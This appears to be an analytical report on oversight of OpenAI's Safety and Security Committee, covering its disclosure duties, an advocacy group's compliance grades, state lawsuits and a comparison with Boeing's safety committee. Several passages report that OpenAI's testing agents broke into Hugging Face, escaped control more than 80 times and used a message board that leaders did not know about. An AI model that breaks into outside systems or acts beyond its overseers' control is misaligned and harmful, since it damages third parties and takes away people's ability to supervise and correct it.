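A company that goes public has to reveal more about how it works. For example, Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that its founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while its trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. OpenAI's prospectus would probably have to explain who can dismiss the chief executive and what the safety committee can block. Bracy's coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses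 such risks. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers would survive a listing.

### The case for working closely with management

These worries are arguably exaggerated. Kolter reported no pushback from management, and he had seen more of the committee's work than any critic. He is also not on the company's board, so he does not have a director's duties to the business.

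The overlap between the boards may matter less on safety than on other subjects, because the mission binds the directors of both organisations on safety questions. Someone who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty on each. The law gives that person no reason to favour profit, although Aprill's remark suggests that the temptation remains. Aprill also thinks the final agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

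Directors who sit on both boards also hear about new models and large contracts early, so they can raise safety concerns before managers have made promises. If the boards shared no members, the nonprofit's directors might learn of important plans only when management chose to present them.

The best argument for closeness to management is that the committee needs its cooperation. Engineers must be willing to run extra tests and managers to volunteer bad news, and no contract can fully compel either. If managers come to see the committee as an opponent, they may answer its questions accurately and offer nothing more. The 2023 board had more legal power over Altman than the present committee does, yet it could not rely on what he told it.

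The chief executive does not need a say in the committee's decision. He can attend the first part of a launch review to explain why he wants to go ahead and to answer questions, then leave before the members discuss it. If he disagrees with a delay, the committee can keep his written reasons with its record. He could still argue his case to the full board, but he would not vote on the board's decision.

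## Checking the committee's work from outside

Most public information about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has come from courts and state officials. Zico Kolter, the chair, disclosed its two formal delays in trial testimony, and California's attorney general published the memorandum that describes the committee's powers. OpenAI has not published the two documents that define those powers in detail.

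### What OpenAI must tell the states and the public

The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed in October 2025 gives outsiders six kinds of information:

| What OpenAI must provide | Who receives it | Must it concern the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| A report on the company's progress toward its mission, at least once a year | The public | No |
| Meetings with the company's senior managers, every quarter | The attorney general | No |
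| Meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, twice a year | The attorney general | No |
| 21 days' notice of certain major changes, such as a change of control | The attorney general | No |
| Advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | The attorney general | Yes |
| The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right | The attorney general | Yes |

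The last two items show the attorney general what the committee may do. Nothing on the list has to show what it has done.

The meetings are the best chance to check the committee's work, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone from the safety committee to attend. The attorney general can meet with the company's managers twice as often as with the nonprofit's directors, who come from a different committee, although some may serve on both. OpenAI and the attorney general's office set the agenda together, so the office could ask to hear from Kolter once a year without managers in the room, but nobody outside the two organizations knows whether it has.

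Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described a similar routine in an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. She said her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's, and that she would sue if she had to. She also expected the safety expert on the board to report any problem immediately, though it is unclear whether she meant to the board or to her. California's memorandum, at least, does not require any director to report to the state.

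The 21-day notice period doesn't start until the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, which makes the rule stronger than it first looks. But it doesn't cover a dangerous launch, a security breach or a dispute between the committee and management.

California's attorney general can go to the San Francisco court over a breach. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If it hadn't, he could take the more drastic step of arguing that his agreement no longer holds.

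Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter in May from more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urging California's attorney general to revisit the deal in light of evidence from *Musk v. Altman*. He doesn't appear to have reopened it. Undoing the restructuring would be extremely disruptive now that investors have put in so much money, so threatening to do so is probably more useful for getting answers than as something California would carry out.

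### The first annual report

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual mission report, so outsiders have no official account of the committee's first year under the agreements.

The report is probably late. OpenAI restructured in late October 2025, and a promise to report "at least annually" most naturally means within 12 months. But the memorandum sets no date, and OpenAI could say it meant to report after the end of its first full financial year, as companies do with their accounts. A delay of a few weeks would hardly justify a lawsuit. If OpenAI hasn't published the report by spring, that excuse will be much weaker.

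OpenAI promised annual, "fully public" reports, which is an improvement on Delaware law. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose only every two years, and only to its stockholders.

The report's content is a bigger worry than its date. OpenAI has to show progress toward its mission, and nearly any success could count as progress for humanity. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI could fill a report with medical research and charitable grants, never mention the committee, and arguably comply. Even a full account of the committee would come from the company the committee oversees.

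Not For Private Gain has proposed eight topics for OpenAI's report. Four are about the committee: what "safety and security" covers, when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and how it learned of incidents. The other four are directors' divided loyalties, how the board judges independence, the effect of a stock market listing, and a promise in the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI has promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping that promise would mean a much longer halt than any launch delay, and OpenAI has not explained who would decide when it applies.

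### How Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI

The fullest outside check so far is the compliance review that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. Its five authors are Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They graded 20 commitments using public information. These nine bear most directly on the committee:

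| Commitment | Paragraph (California / Delaware) | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety matters | 8 / 6 | Potentially noncompliant | The charter has the clause, but the year's incidents cast doubt on the company's priorities |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right | 9 / 7 | Presumed compliant | The committee still exists, but OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract |
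| The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe company meetings | 10 / 8 | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair and presumably has access |
| The committee can require safety measures and halt releases | 11 / 9 | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | 13 / 11 | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for oversight |
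| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | 14 / 12 | To be determined | The deadline had not passed |
| The company publishes annual reports | 17 / 15 | To be determined | None had appeared |
| OpenAI meets the attorneys general regularly | 18 / 16 | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| Directors on both boards take annual training | 21 / 19 | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation |

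The most common grade, given to eight of the 20 commitments, is "presumed compliant". It mostly means the authors found no sign of a breach in areas where a breach would usually be invisible. They gave five commitments a plain "compliant" and none a plain "noncompliant". Counting "presumed compliant" and "compliant" together would give 13 passes out of 20 and make OpenAI's record look much better documented than it is.

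The harshest grade that bears on the committee is for paragraph 8, which tells the company's directors what they may consider when they decide on safety. This grade is also the hardest to support. The review cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents as reasons to doubt that the company is following the paragraph. But on-call staff, not directors, advised on June 27 that the cyber evaluation could continue, and a bad outcome doesn't show that anyone put profit first, though board minutes might. The grade for resources has firmer support, because a committee with its own staff would have little reason to hide them.

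Besides the gaps in the committee's own record, the authors could not determine some basic facts. They found no public confirmation that the company has set up the audit, pay and nominations committees that the agreements require, or of who sits on them. They also could not tell whether OpenAI has changed how it supports the safety committee since the breach.

Readers should bear in mind that the authors opposed the restructuring and still call it "a major loss for the public". Whitmer has since become one of the lawyers suing OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which he and others filed in November for four advocacy groups, accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of unfair business practices. But the review credits OpenAI on several points and cites public documents that anyone can check.

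OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the review. In 2025, when OpenAI restructured, CalMatters asked it for details of the safeguards and also got no response.

One grade is already out of date because Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. Overall, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum governance requirements "but not the intent".

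The report card also describes a financial tie that Not For Private Gain did not list. According to evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, committee member Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. This tie may matter more than his company's use of OpenAI's models, because a chip supplier benefits when its customers build and run more AI. Outsiders learned of it through a lawsuit, although the company could have disclosed it.

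The report card is less reliable on what the memorandum requires. The memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit what it reasonably needs, and does not mention the safety committee at that point. The report card suggests that the nonprofit must properly staff the committee.

### The states' actions after the Hugging Face breach

Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

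The states relied on consumer protection and privacy laws. Pennsylvania's announcement doesn't mention the committee or the 2025 agreements, which is unsurprising because only California and Delaware have agreements to enforce, and neither joined the letter. The demand to stop testing went beyond the committee's clearest power, which covers releases.

A company that receives a letter like this, with a demand to preserve documents, can face penalties in later lawsuits if it destroys them, even though the letter is not a court order. Those documents should include whatever staff told the committee before and after the breach.

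California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful and misleading business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

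*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

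Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and California could win both without proving that the committee neglected its duties. This was probably easier than suing for breach. The memorandum binds only the nonprofit and sets no penalties, and to prove a breach California would need evidence about a committee whose work is confidential. The memorandum also leaves both sides free to assert their rights in other cases.

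The complaint suggests that the regular meetings have not told the state enough. OpenAI admitted to California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Yet Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding more, and this is one side's account. But if a state struggles to get details even with subpoena power, journalists and customers are unlikely to get them.

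The lawsuit could still reveal what the committee did. Parties to a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses. Because the nonprofit is a defendant, California could ask it directly for the committee's minutes. OpenAI would no doubt ask the judge to seal much of that material.

*OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked securities regulators to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

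### Boeing's safety committee

Board safety committees at AI companies are too new to have much of a record. Boeing has a longer one, and outsiders have seen far more of it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then used a Delaware law that lets them inspect a company's internal records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct. The hundreds of thousands of pages Boeing handed over showed that before the crashes, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, the full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to bring safety problems to the directors.

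Boeing's shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf. Delaware law allows such a claim if directors make no good-faith effort to set up a system for hearing about the company's central risks, or if they ignore its warnings. Judges usually dismiss these cases early, but in September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

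Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable. No court did, because the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The ruling also does not require every company to have a safety committee. A full board that regularly discussed safety might have satisfied the law.

Boeing's board created the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 to oversee the safe design, production and operation of its aircraft. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX carrying 177 people. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, reported a month later that four bolts meant to hold the panel appeared to be missing. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory to allow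 repairs to nearby rivets, and Boeing could find no record of the removal.

One accident is not enough to conclude that Boeing's committee was useless, because nobody knows how many problems the company would have had without it. The committee also oversaw safety in general and did not clear each aircraft for delivery. OpenAI launches only a few frontier models a year, so its directors can examine each one far more closely than Boeing's could each plane.

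The accident shows that creating a committee doesn't ensure that directors hear what happens on the factory floor. In February 2024, a panel of experts that the Federal Aviation Administration had convened after the MAX crashes reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of its safety culture. OpenAI had a similar gap in the summer of 2026, when responders knew about the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not.

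Boeing also differs from OpenAI in how much outsiders can find out. The accident investigators did not need Boeing's permission to examine the aircraft or publish what they found. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose which dates they examined.

Shareholders are a weaker check at OpenAI as well. The safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. If the company lists its stock, investors may be able to inspect the company's board papers, but the nonprofit would hold the committee's minutes. Delaware also narrowed inspection rights in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and materials given to directors. The attorneys general are the closest equivalent to Boeing's shareholders for inspecting the committee's papers.

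### What a committee could safely disclose

A committee can publish a good deal about its work without helping a rival or a hacker, because outsiders mostly need dates, numbers and decisions. An entry about one launch might read like this invented example:

> The committee received the full briefing on Model A 14 days before the planned launch and asked for one missing test. Management wanted to keep the date, but the launch moved back nine days. An outside firm confirmed the result, and the committee approved the launch by four votes to one.

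That entry contains no technical secrets, but it would give the public more information than OpenAI has disclosed about either of the committee's two formal delays.

The committee should write the account itself and let any member add a dissent. American listed companies must already publish a short annual report from the audit committee, disclose how often board committees met, and name directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings. Those rules may never apply to OpenAI's safety committee, even if OpenAI goes public, because the committee is part of the nonprofit. In that case, it would have to disclose this information voluntarily.

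Some facts are too sensitive to publish immediately. The committee could wait 90 days after each decision before publishing, use letters in place of the names of unreleased models, and give the full version to the attorneys general so they can check the public one against it. OpenAI already accepts something similar for its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets rules for what the company's outside assessors may publish and when.

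An outsider who wants to judge a committee should look for these disclosures:

| Disclosure | What it would help an outsider judge | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of the committee's powers, including how the board can overrule it | Whether management can lawfully launch without its approval | Descriptions of security systems |
| Each member's financial ties to the company, its customers and its suppliers | Whether members gain from a launch | Exact personal wealth |
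| The number of launches reviewed, and how long before each one the full briefing arrived | Whether members had time to object | Test questions and detailed results |
| Every delay, formal or informal, with its length and whether management had wanted to launch | Whether the committee changes decisions | The technical flaw |
| The type of condition set, whether the company met it, and who checked | Whether delays led to fixes | How the fix works |
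| Models that management dropped or held back before the committee's review | Whether few delays mean a lax committee or cautious managers | Model names and designs |
| The number of serious incidents, and the time from first detection to the committee's notice | Whether bad news reaches the directors | Vulnerabilities that remain open |
| The committee's budget, its staff and the days members spent on reviews | Whether it can check what management tells it | Names of junior staff |
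| Split votes, and any decision the full board reversed | Whether members disagree, and who prevails | How each member voted |
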